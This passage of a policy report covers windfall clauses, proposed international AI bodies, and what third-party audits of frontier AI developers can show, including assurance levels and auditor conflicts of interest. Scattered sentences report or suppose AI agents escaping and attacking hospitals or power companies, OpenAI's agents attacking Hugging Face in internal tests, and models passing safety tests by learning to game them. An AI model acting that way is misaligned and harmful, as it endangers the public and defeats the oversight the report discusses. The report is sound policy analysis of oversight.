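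OpenAI's old profit cap was a harsher version of the same idea. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit received nothing until they had all reached the cap. The table compares that arrangement with owning 26% of the shares, as the Foundation did after the restructuring.

| Total paid out over the company's life | Nonprofit's share under the cap | With 26% of the shares |
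|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The actual terms were more complicated, but the trade was similar. Giving up the cap left the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse off if OpenAI earns a large part of the world's income. The cap was meant for the second case, and OpenAI removed it when investors asked for different terms.

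Someone must also decide where the money from the windfall clause goes. Shared equally, $240 billion would come to about $700 for each American or $29 for each person in the world. The report leaves this choice open and suggests only that the money should do as much good as possible per dollar. A firm that chose the recipients could fund hospitals in the districts of politicians who regulate it. An elected legislature would have more right to choose, but only on behalf of its own country.

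O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that American corporate law allows a company to sign such a promise. It is less clear whether the company would keep it. Signing costs almost nothing while the threshold is remote, so firms are more likely to sign, but a signature is weak evidence of how they will behave later. A firm that owes $240 billion a year could spend $10 billion a year on lawyers and lobbyists to escape the obligation and come out far ahead if they succeed. It could also try to move its profits to a subsidiary that never signed.

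A contract can make this harder by binding subsidiaries and later owners and giving a named body the right to sue. Anthropic could rewrite its pause pledge because no outsider had the right to enforce it. Better still, a company could hand over shares now, while it still wants to look generous, so that the recipient doesn't have to rely on its goodwill after it becomes rich.

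## What international organisations can do

A tax or public stake in one country does little for people elsewhere, who face many of the same risks. Kenya, for example, has no frontier developer. An escaped AI agent could still break into a Nairobi hospital's computer systems, and Kenyans can't vote for the governments that supervise the company responsible.

Proposals for international AI organisations combine five functions, most of them borrowed from an existing body:

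| Function | Usual model | What Kenya might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Information |
| Setting standards | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A voice in the rules |
| Inspecting | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Evidence that foreign developers obey the rules |
| Building AI jointly | CERN, the European physics laboratory | A share in a model, and work for its researchers |
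| Sharing access or income | Intelsat, a satellite network that many countries once owned together | Models, chips or money |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares AI with all of these except Intelsat and finds problems with each comparison. Five of its 11 authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor, but the paper openly discusses how hard any of this would be.

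### A climate panel for AI

The IPCC reviews climate research so that governments can argue from the same facts. The UN now has a similar body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Member states adopted its founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The panel's 40 experts review existing research and report every year.

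International panels that assess AI risks have much less research to review than climate scientists do. Ho and co-authors note that one recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. Developers also hold much of the best evidence. If a company keeps a worrying test result to itself, a panel will probably never see it.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments were due to meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Governments that would struggle to pay for their own assessment, such as Kenya's, can use the panel's for free.

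In September 2024, UN member states agreed to create the panel, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), so its first report took 21 months. By Epoch AI's figures, the top-ranked model changes about a dozen times in 21 months. The IPCC is even slower, publishing its reports every five to seven years. A group led by Saudi Arabia, India and Russia wants to postpone the next series from 2028 to 2029, La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* reports. According to Nieuws.nl's *IPCC bereikt akkoord over budget voor 2027*, one of the IPCC's co-chairs suspects deliberate delay.

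Governments help choose the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries, which gives them chances to obstruct it. Member states gave the UN's AI panel more independence, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that governments may ignore findings they had no part in. Faster reports also leave less time for outside scientists to catch mistakes.

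Independence from companies may be harder to achieve. Four of the panel's 40 experts have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026) alleges in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel also has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses. Excluding everyone with such ties would make the panel look more independent, but it would also remove people with inside knowledge of how frontier models work.

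A panel like this doesn't have to cost much. The IPCC's budget for 2027 is about 10 million Swiss francs ($11.7 million), because thousands of scientists work for it unpaid. But the UN office that helps run the AI panel and the dialogue had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*. An office that relies on voluntary funding can't easily turn down a donor with an interest in the panel's findings.

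### Common standards

ICAO sets safety standards for civil aviation and checks whether countries apply them. An AI standards body would have a harder job in one respect, because a developer can change a model every few weeks, while an airliner's design may stay much the same for years. It would also have to decide which models to cover when billions of people already use AI and last year's frontier model may be widely available. Ho and co-authors suggest letting a small group of countries act first on urgent risks. Countries outside that group, such as Kenya, would then be joining a system whose rules others had written.

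Government testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute do much of the practical work. They cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Kenya helped to found in 2024 under an earlier name. The network has no authority over developers, but it can make test results comparable. Suppose one institute finds that a model helps novices complete 30% of a set of laboratory tasks, and another reports 60% for a rival model. If the institutes used different tasks, Kenya's health ministry can't tell from these figures which model is more dangerous.

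The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also mentions the network. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a public repository for testing tools and methods. Kenya didn't sign but could use both the results and the repository. The developers also promised to have ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use.

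Their promise on outside checks is much weaker. They will support independent evaluation where it is proportionate to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could probably keep the promise without changing anything. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, supports the declaration's contents but told Global News that they will never work without regulators to follow up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

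### Inspection, and the call for a new agency

Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including Kenya's president, William Ruto, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) from the President of the Republic of Finland. The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

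Finland's foreign ministry later said nearly 30 countries supported the statement, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The statement isn't binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, personally favours a UN body modelled on the IAEA, but he left the form open so as not to lose governments that distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The organisers also avoided asking anyone to slow down.

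The IAEA's inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Training a frontier model also leaves physical traces, because it takes many chips and a lot of electricity, and Ho and co-authors think these traces could help inspectors find large training runs. But the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer homework questions, so inspectors would have to know what software the chips were running. Counting chips also wouldn't reveal whether someone had copied a finished model to another country, which could happen overnight because the model is a file.

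A treaty between hostile states would need much stronger assurance than an ordinary company audit, because governments may fear that inspectors will steal secrets or that a rival will cheat anyway. Ho and co-authors suggest automated monitoring of large training runs, which might reveal less to a rival than a human inspector would. They warn that negotiations over verification are always difficult and often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention.

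Inspectors would need the agreement of the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers. Neither signed the September statement, and both had rejected calls to slow down, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI later that week, and Axios reported afterwards that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. Washington also announced a channel for AI incidents. This could be very useful if an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, and Beijing had to decide whether the attack was deliberate. But the channel gives neither country inspection rights, and Kenya is not part of it.

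### Building AI together

CERN's members share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. Ho and co-authors describe a similar project for AI safety, with its own compute, engineers and access to leading models. The comparison is weakest on access because frontier models, unlike particle collisions, are commercial products. A model may be its owner's most valuable secret, and a visiting researcher might copy it. The project could also draw safety staff away from the developers, where they can see problems as they arise.

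The access problem looks manageable for some kinds of research. Outsiders can develop many tests without seeing a model's parameters. Research into a model's inner workings requires the parameters, but perhaps not those of the newest model. A safety project could therefore start with older models and limited access, then ask for more once it has shown it can keep secrets.

Governments have only begun to cooperate on building the models themselves. According to AI Governance Tracker, Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026, building on an earlier agreement whose possible areas of work included compute infrastructure and frontier AI. In the race model described earlier, a joint developer that competed with the existing companies would add another team, which might make all the teams hurry.

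Governments could avoid this by giving the joint project the sole right to train frontier models. The project would then be a monopoly with unusually strong legal protection. No competitor could expose its mistakes, and the governments that ought to supervise it would also own it. Kenya's influence would depend on the voting rules. If votes were proportional to contributions and Kenya paid 0.1% of the costs, it would have 0.1% of the votes. If there were 50 members with one vote each, it would have 2%, but the countries paying most of the costs might leave.

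A joint project that did only safety research would carry much less of this risk. If a joint project trained frontier models, a separate organisation should inspect it, because a developer that assesses its own models has the same conflict of interest whether shareholders or states own it.

### Sharing access and income

Intelsat began in 1964, before there was much of a commercial satellite market, so governments could agree on joint ownership while few private companies had anything to lose. In AI, private owners already hold assets worth trillions of dollars. A satellite also has a fairly narrow use, whereas a model that helps Kenyan programmers fix software may also help criminals attack it.

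Ho and co-authors look to the example of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for low-income countries. A similar organisation could buy access to closed models for Kenyan schools and clinics while the parameters stayed with the developer. Keeping the parameters there would limit misuse, but the developer or its government could still cut Kenya off. Kenya would also need money for reliable electricity, trained staff and models that work well in Swahili.

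An international fund could make Kenya more independent by giving it chips. *AI development is being hijacked by Big Tech and rich nations* (Rajani, 2024) reports that in 2024 none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. With 800 chips of the kind in the earlier examples, Kenya could run 100 copies of a trillion-parameter open-weight model, which would be a serious resource for universities and hospitals. Training a model like Kimi K2.5 would occupy all 800 chips for about seven months.

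Rajani belonged to a UN advisory body that recommended a global fund for this purpose. The idea has made little progress. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he had proposed a fund for AI capacity-building and that a UN-supported network had 27 training and research centres across five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

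Sharing income would require a rule for dividing it. Kenya has about 0.7% of the world's people, so an equal share per person of a $10 billion annual pool would bring it about $70 million, a little over a dollar each. If shares instead depended on each country's use of AI, as ownership of Intelsat broadly depended on use of its satellites, and Kenya accounted for 0.1% of use, it would get $10 million. Only a pool on the scale of the $240 billion in the windfall clause example would make a large difference. An equal share per person of that amount would bring Kenya about $1.7 billion a year.

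### Whether middle powers can compel anyone

No international body that exists in late 2026 can force a developer to do anything. Ho and co-authors point out that countries sometimes follow international rules without being forced to. Many governments that aren't full members of the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, still apply its standards because they think it is in their interest. States also refuse flights from places that lack ICAO certification, and Ho and co-authors suggest that they could restrict AI imports in the same way.

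Middle powers could make market access conditional on an audit of each company. Certifying countries would work badly for AI, because it would punish a careful American developer for the US government's failure to pass a law. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries and California could pool their economic influence to get the largest companies to follow the September statement.

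Suppose a developer earns $150 million a year in profit from each of 20 countries, and proper audits would cost it $1 billion a year in fees and delays. The developer would leave Kenya if Kenya alone required the audits, but it would accept them if all 20 countries did, because leaving them all would cost it $3 billion a year.

The developer might still refuse, expecting the countries to back down. Businesses there would lose their best AI tools and would soon complain to their governments. Open-weight models only a few months behind would reduce the loss, but some of those might never have been audited either, and border checks can't stop people from downloading them. The audits would also have to cover what happens inside the company, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests.

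Some middle powers, such as the Netherlands and Japan, also have influence because they make equipment that chip factories need. Both countries signed the Paris declaration, and both have restricted exports to China, but they did so alongside the United States. Using export controls against American companies would be far riskier because the United States could retaliate.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework for evaluating commercial AI will be very hard to create unless the United States has its own first. He is probably right about a framework that covers every leading developer. But a market-access rule could start without the United States, because American companies want to sell abroad regardless of what their own government requires.

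Guterres has asked governments to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Britain plans to make AI a main focus of its G20 presidency in 2027. The United States, China and several governments that signed the September statement all belong to the G20, so the middle powers could find out there whether a common audit requirement would make the two leading states more or less willing to negotiate.

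## What counts as a third-party audit

A country that let AI companies in only after an audit would have to decide which checks count as one. People use the word for many kinds of outside scrutiny, some much weaker than others. In the strict sense, a third-party audit has five parts:

1. A body outside the company does the checking.
2. It checks a particular claim or practice.
3. It compares what it finds with a standard, such as a law, an industry norm or the company's own safety framework.
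4. It uses evidence that the public can't see.
5. It reports a conclusion to people who will rely on it and who aren't responsible for the work it checked.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imagined model from earlier, claims that it tested Heron for biological dangers before letting its engineers use it, as its safety framework requires. An auditor could compare the dates on the test logs with the date the engineers got access, interview the people who ran the tests, and tell a regulator whether the claim is true. The auditor would need the logs to do more than repeat the company's word, and the framework to judge whether the tests took place soon enough.

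### Evaluations, reviews, certificates and inspections

An evaluation produces a measurement. Testers might find that Heron answers 62% of a set of virology questions correctly, but someone has to compare that score with a standard to decide whether Heron passes. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. A successful attempt reveals a flaw, but if the testers give up after two weeks, a more patient attacker might still succeed. An auditor can use both kinds of test as evidence.

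A compliance review comes closer to an audit. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They avoid the word "audit" because it usually implies a legal duty, a more formal process and greater confidence in the result. A compliance review can still have all five parts of an audit, but the most basic version they describe might not. An accounting firm looks at material such as public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical specialists also examine internal procedures, staff practice and computer systems every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

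Neither version would show whether the framework itself is any good, as an adequacy review would. If Heron's framework required tests once a year, the developer could comply fully while a dangerous ability went unnoticed for eleven months.

A certificate lets customers rely on a finding without reading the report behind it. Anthropic holds one for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, but it doesn't cover whether Claude would help someone make a weapon. An audit may be voluntary, but a company can't decline a state inspection, because officials use legal powers to enter and examine.

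### From hiring software to frontier models

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, argued for outside audits shortly before ChatGPT appeared, when much of the concern was about biased software in areas like hiring and policing. They use the conventional distinction between first-party audits, in which a company checks its own product, second-party audits, in which a customer checks what it is buying, and third-party audits, in which an ostensibly independent body does the checking. Third-party auditors include private laboratories that test children's products and government inspectors who visit nursing homes.

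Raji and her co-authors compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment. The systems differed in how they chose what to audit, how independent the auditors were, what they could see, what professional rules they followed and what happened after the audit. The researchers warn that an audit may be no different in practice from a company checking itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope, limits access and faces few consequences.

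They proposed a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, so that auditors would know where to look, and a board to oversee the auditors. They also wanted auditors to answer narrower questions. It is much easier to settle whether an advertising platform breaks a particular section of the Fair Housing Act than whether it is "biased", a word an auditor could argue about for months.

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues applied the idea to frontier models in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023). They set out six requirements, abbreviated as ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. The least obvious, a searching attitude, means that outsiders have to look for problems nobody has listed, because a developer could tune a model to pass a known test. Volkswagen did something similar when it designed cars to meet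 emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. Anderljung and colleagues suggest thinking of these outsiders as scientists rather than auditors.

Under resources, they recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before releasing a frontier model, but SecureBio had four days to scrutinize Astra.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that advocates independent audits of frontier models. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies, as well as the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI and might gain if audits became common.

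Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) published a detailed plan, *Frontier AI Auditing*, alongside the launch. Auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The plan leaves out broader effects, such as changes to the economy.

The authors want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of everything else. They call this an abstraction error. With Heron, it could happen in at least four ways:

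- The auditor tests the public version, while engineers use another version with fewer safeguards.
- The auditor finishes in March. In April the developer gives Heron a web browser and loosens a filter, so the results no longer apply.
- Heron refuses to write a complete cyberattack but writes harmless-looking pieces that another program assembles into one.
- The public service is well protected, but a thief can copy Heron's parameters from a research server and run them without any of the protections.

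An auditor has to study a company's chips and management as well as its models, including models it uses only internally. If the company has 100,000 chips and its records account for only 70,000 of them, the other 30,000 might have been idle or training a model that nobody had mentioned. Records of who approved a release, and interviews with people who objected, help the auditor decide how far to trust the company's paperwork.

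### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and his co-authors grade audits on AI Assurance Levels from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The level describes how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is, so an audit at AAL-4, the highest level, could conclude that a developer is reckless.

| Level | Time | What auditors can examine | What could still fool them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, some with filters off, plus a few internal documents and interviews | Any deliberate concealment |
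| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' parameters, and any system, process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with independent teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody knows about yet |

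At AAL-1, auditors trust most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rerun some of the company's tests, compare what staff do with what the policies require, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness, but the auditors still assume that nobody is deceiving them.

AAL-3 auditors follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and their certificate lapses or drops to a lower grade when something important changes. AAL-4 is for a company or country that would take every opportunity to cheat. Its proponents think it might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety. Surprise inspections matter at this level because people prepare for the ones they expect. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients reported cleaner conditions during inspection periods.

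The paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an audit at either of the top two levels several million dollars a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $7.7 million an hour, so fees are unlikely to deter a leading developer. Delays and the risk of leaking secrets would probably worry a developer more.

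In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at that level. Most evaluators didn't reach even the lowest level because they had only the access that ordinary users have. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 if companies and others invested heavily.

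The METR researchers who began working inside Anthropic in October have access that looks closer to AAL-2, but to reach that level they would also have to check Anthropic's claims against a standard, rerun some of its tests and report a conclusion. AAL-1 is still the safer description of the best established practice.

### Four borderline cases

A test through a public interface isn't an audit, because the tester sees only what any customer could see. If a university team buys a Heron subscription and gets the model to explain how to break into a hospital's network, it has disproved the developer's claim that Heron refuses such requests. But the team couldn't have confirmed the claim this way, since even a hundred refusals wouldn't rule out a way around the filter.

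Such tests can still be more valuable than official ones. NIST, the US standards agency, regularly tests face-recognition software, but before an outside study called Gender Shades, it didn't measure differences between racial groups. According to Raji and her co-authors, NIST had missed for years that the software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. They call Gender Shades an audit but acknowledge that the term doesn't conventionally cover such outside research.

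**A consultancy hired by the developer** can carry out a third-party audit. Payment weakens the consultancy's independence, but the developer's control over the findings does more to disqualify the work. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned a review from a consultancy called ORCAA. HireVue controlled the scope, announced the results through its own publicity channels and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read them. Outsiders had little chance to find out what the consultants hadn't examined. If Heron's developer hired a consultancy but let it choose its own methods and send a bad result to a regulator, the work would be an audit, though not an especially independent one.

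A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment. Outsiders can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can test the developer's conclusions with their own methods. They can also supplement its staff, for example by designing a biology test that the company lacks the expertise to write.

Confirmation comes closest to an audit, while supplementation is expert help. If a visiting researcher finds a hole in Heron's monitoring and the engineers fix it, everyone is safer, but nobody outside has learned anything about the company. The researcher would also be a poor choice to audit the repaired system because they helped design it. An outsider who reports to the company's board is harder to classify, because the directors may not know what their engineers are doing and have the power to act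 on what they learn.

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, both government bodies, have run voluntary tests of models before release, sometimes with access to internal documents and the models' written reasoning. They found safety problems that developers then fixed. An outside body does these tests using non-public evidence, but a test that only measures what a model can do is an evaluation, not an audit. It becomes an audit if the institute also compares the result with the developer's own danger threshold and reports whether the developer met its obligations. Even then it is not a state inspection, because the developer was free to refuse.

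### What a pass tells us

Suppose 1,000 AI systems go to an auditor, and 200 of them are unsafe. The audit catches 60% of the unsafe systems, so 120 fail and 80 pass. It also wrongly fails 10% of the 800 safe ones, so 80 fail and 720 pass. Of the 800 systems that pass, 80 (10%) are unsafe.

A system that passes the audit has a 10% chance of being unsafe, down from 20% before the audit. If the audit had caught only 30% of the unsafe systems, 140 of the 860 that passed would have been unsafe, or about 16%, so a pass would have been weak evidence of safety.

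The general formula is

P(unsafe | pass) = u(1 − c) / [u(1 − c) + (1 − u)(1 − f)],

where u is the share of systems that are unsafe, c is the share of unsafe systems that the audit catches, and f is the share of safe systems that it wrongly fails. With f still at 10%, the share of passing systems that are unsafe comes to:

| Share of all systems that are unsafe | Audit catches 30% | Audit catches 60% | Audit catches 90% |
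|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 16% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 44% | 31% | 10% |

An excellent audit of a dangerous industry can therefore leave as much risk as a mediocre audit of a safer one. Higher assurance levels should catch more unsafe systems, but Brundage and his co-authors grade the auditors' work and don't estimate what percentage of unsafe systems each level would catch.

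Failing also doesn't prove that a system is unsafe. In the first example, 80 of the 200 systems that fail are safe, and the developers of those 80 would have good reason to object.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, worries about auditors competing for business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade bundles of loans. If one agency wouldn't give a bundle the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Suppose developers in the example can also try another auditor, and every system that fails goes to a second one that is equally strict and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Then 128 unsafe systems and 792 safe ones pass, and the share of passing systems that are unsafe rises from 10% to about 14%. A more lenient second auditor would raise that share further.

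Passing an audit can even do harm if it makes people careless. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that its AI system is unsafe, so staff check everything it produces. With those checks, an unsafe system would cost the hospital $1 million, so the expected loss is $200,000. After the system passes an audit, the hospital lowers its estimate to 10% and staff stop checking. An unsafe system would now cost $3 million, so the expected loss rises to $300,000 because the hospital read too much into an audit that was still informative.

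### Whether there is anything to audit yet

Auditors can't catch 60% of unsafe systems unless they can recognise one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, doubts that they can do this for the risk that people lose control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

She argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that a model that does well on a test of its intentions may just have learned during training how to pass such tests. She also argues that companies' claims about the risk are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. For example, an auditor could not check a statement by Heron's developer that it "takes appropriate steps to keep Heron under control".

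Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluations, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Auditors also have no agreed standard. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators called for one in a letter in September 2026, and California's governor asked a group of experts whether the state should define an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

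Cotra would rather have outsiders produce new evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risk and devising ways to test them, and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy safeguards that work, and scientists with no stake in the industry could join the debate about standards. The public could also see which evaluators were competent, whereas a verdict alone doesn't show whether an evaluator was careful or just friendly to the company.

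But much of what an auditor checks doesn't depend on this science. An auditor can find out whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether the model it released was the model it tested, and who approved an exception. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in its safeguards. Checking those patches would have required engineers and access, but no theory of how models form intentions. Information security also has better-established methods, since companies have long hired outsiders to try to break into their systems.

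Checks of this kind can change behaviour too. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. Employees may also tell an outside reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers.

The reply is weaker if the rules themselves are poor, because an auditor could then certify that a company had carefully followed a useless procedure. Cotra's objection therefore rules out, for now, a confident statement that a powerful model poses little risk of escaping human control. An auditor could still honestly report narrower findings, such as that Heron's developer ran every test in its framework, and that nobody yet knows how much those tests reveal about what Heron would do when it detected no monitoring.

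## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

Even an auditor who sticks to narrow findings has to make judgements. Suppose Heron's developer ran every biology test in its framework but shortened one from five days to two. The auditor could call this a minor deviation or a failure to follow the framework. Either description is defensible, so the developer may get the one it prefers without anybody lying.

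Several things can bias that judgement: who selects and pays the auditor, who can end the audit, what the auditor owns, where they hope to work next, and who their friends are. An auditor can be independent in some of these ways but not others.

### How an honest auditor can go wrong

Selection can bias findings even if no auditor changes their mind. Suppose four out of ten auditors would call the shortened test a failure. A developer that knows their reputations can hire one of the other six, and the public will read only the lenient view. Experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

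A developer can also bring in outside testers but judge the results itself. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which outside testers chose their own methods and handed over their data. The company's experts then rated how severe the problems were and wrote the reports.

Payment can affect which findings an auditor checks most closely. If one developer provides 60% of an auditor's income, the auditor may spend an extra week checking a finding that would anger the developer, but accept a welcome one at once. Even if each check is sound, this uneven scrutiny filters out more unfavorable findings than favorable ones.

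Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some evaluators will have worked for AI companies and may still hold shares they can't yet sell. An evaluator with $2 million of shares in Heron's developer would lose $100,000 if a harsh report cut the price by 5%. Koivula and Tlaie also worry about evaluators who later take jobs at companies they assessed. Someone hoping for such a job can soften a report without hiding anything, by writing "opportunity for improvement" instead of "failure".

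Social ties are harder to forbid. The six METR researchers have desks at Anthropic, and the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. After months of lunches with the team that monitors Claude, an evaluator will know how hard those people work and may give them the benefit of the doubt. But the evaluator may also learn about a problem that nobody wrote down.

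A company's power to end an audit can influence the findings even if the company never uses it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR writes that it tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A reader commented below the report that, by METR's own account, companies could leave the process silently at any time. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it falsified any. But a legislator would want to know which company was the most careless, and METR had a reason not to make that easy to see.

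A developer can also put pressure on the employees who talk to an auditor. OpenAI fired three people in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes Balesni's account. Whoever is right, employees who saw colleagues fired may tell auditors less.

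### Enron and the rating agencies

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from it. Koivula and Tlaie write that when signs of fraud appeared in the early 2000s, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions when Enron collapsed.

Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their bundles of loans, which created a similar conflict. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of how such conflicts affect ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency. The team closer to the business side judged bundles less accurately than the team that monitored them afterwards, and the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the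 same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed most when the agency paid by companies seemed to have the most business to lose.

The reforms that followed mostly left clients in charge of hiring. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients and created a body to oversee auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their work upfront, which made it harder for a bank to withhold the fee from an agency whose rating it disliked.

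Andersen is a single case, and the two rating studies compare teams and agencies that may have differed in other ways, so this evidence doesn't show how much auditors would change if their clients stopped choosing and paying them. Duflo and her co-authors tested this in an experiment.

### The Gujarat experiment

Highly polluting plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Under the usual system, each plant hires a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and smoke, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

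Under the rules, a team can audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm can't keep a client for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate. Even so, many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. Plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees.

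The sample consisted of all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported.
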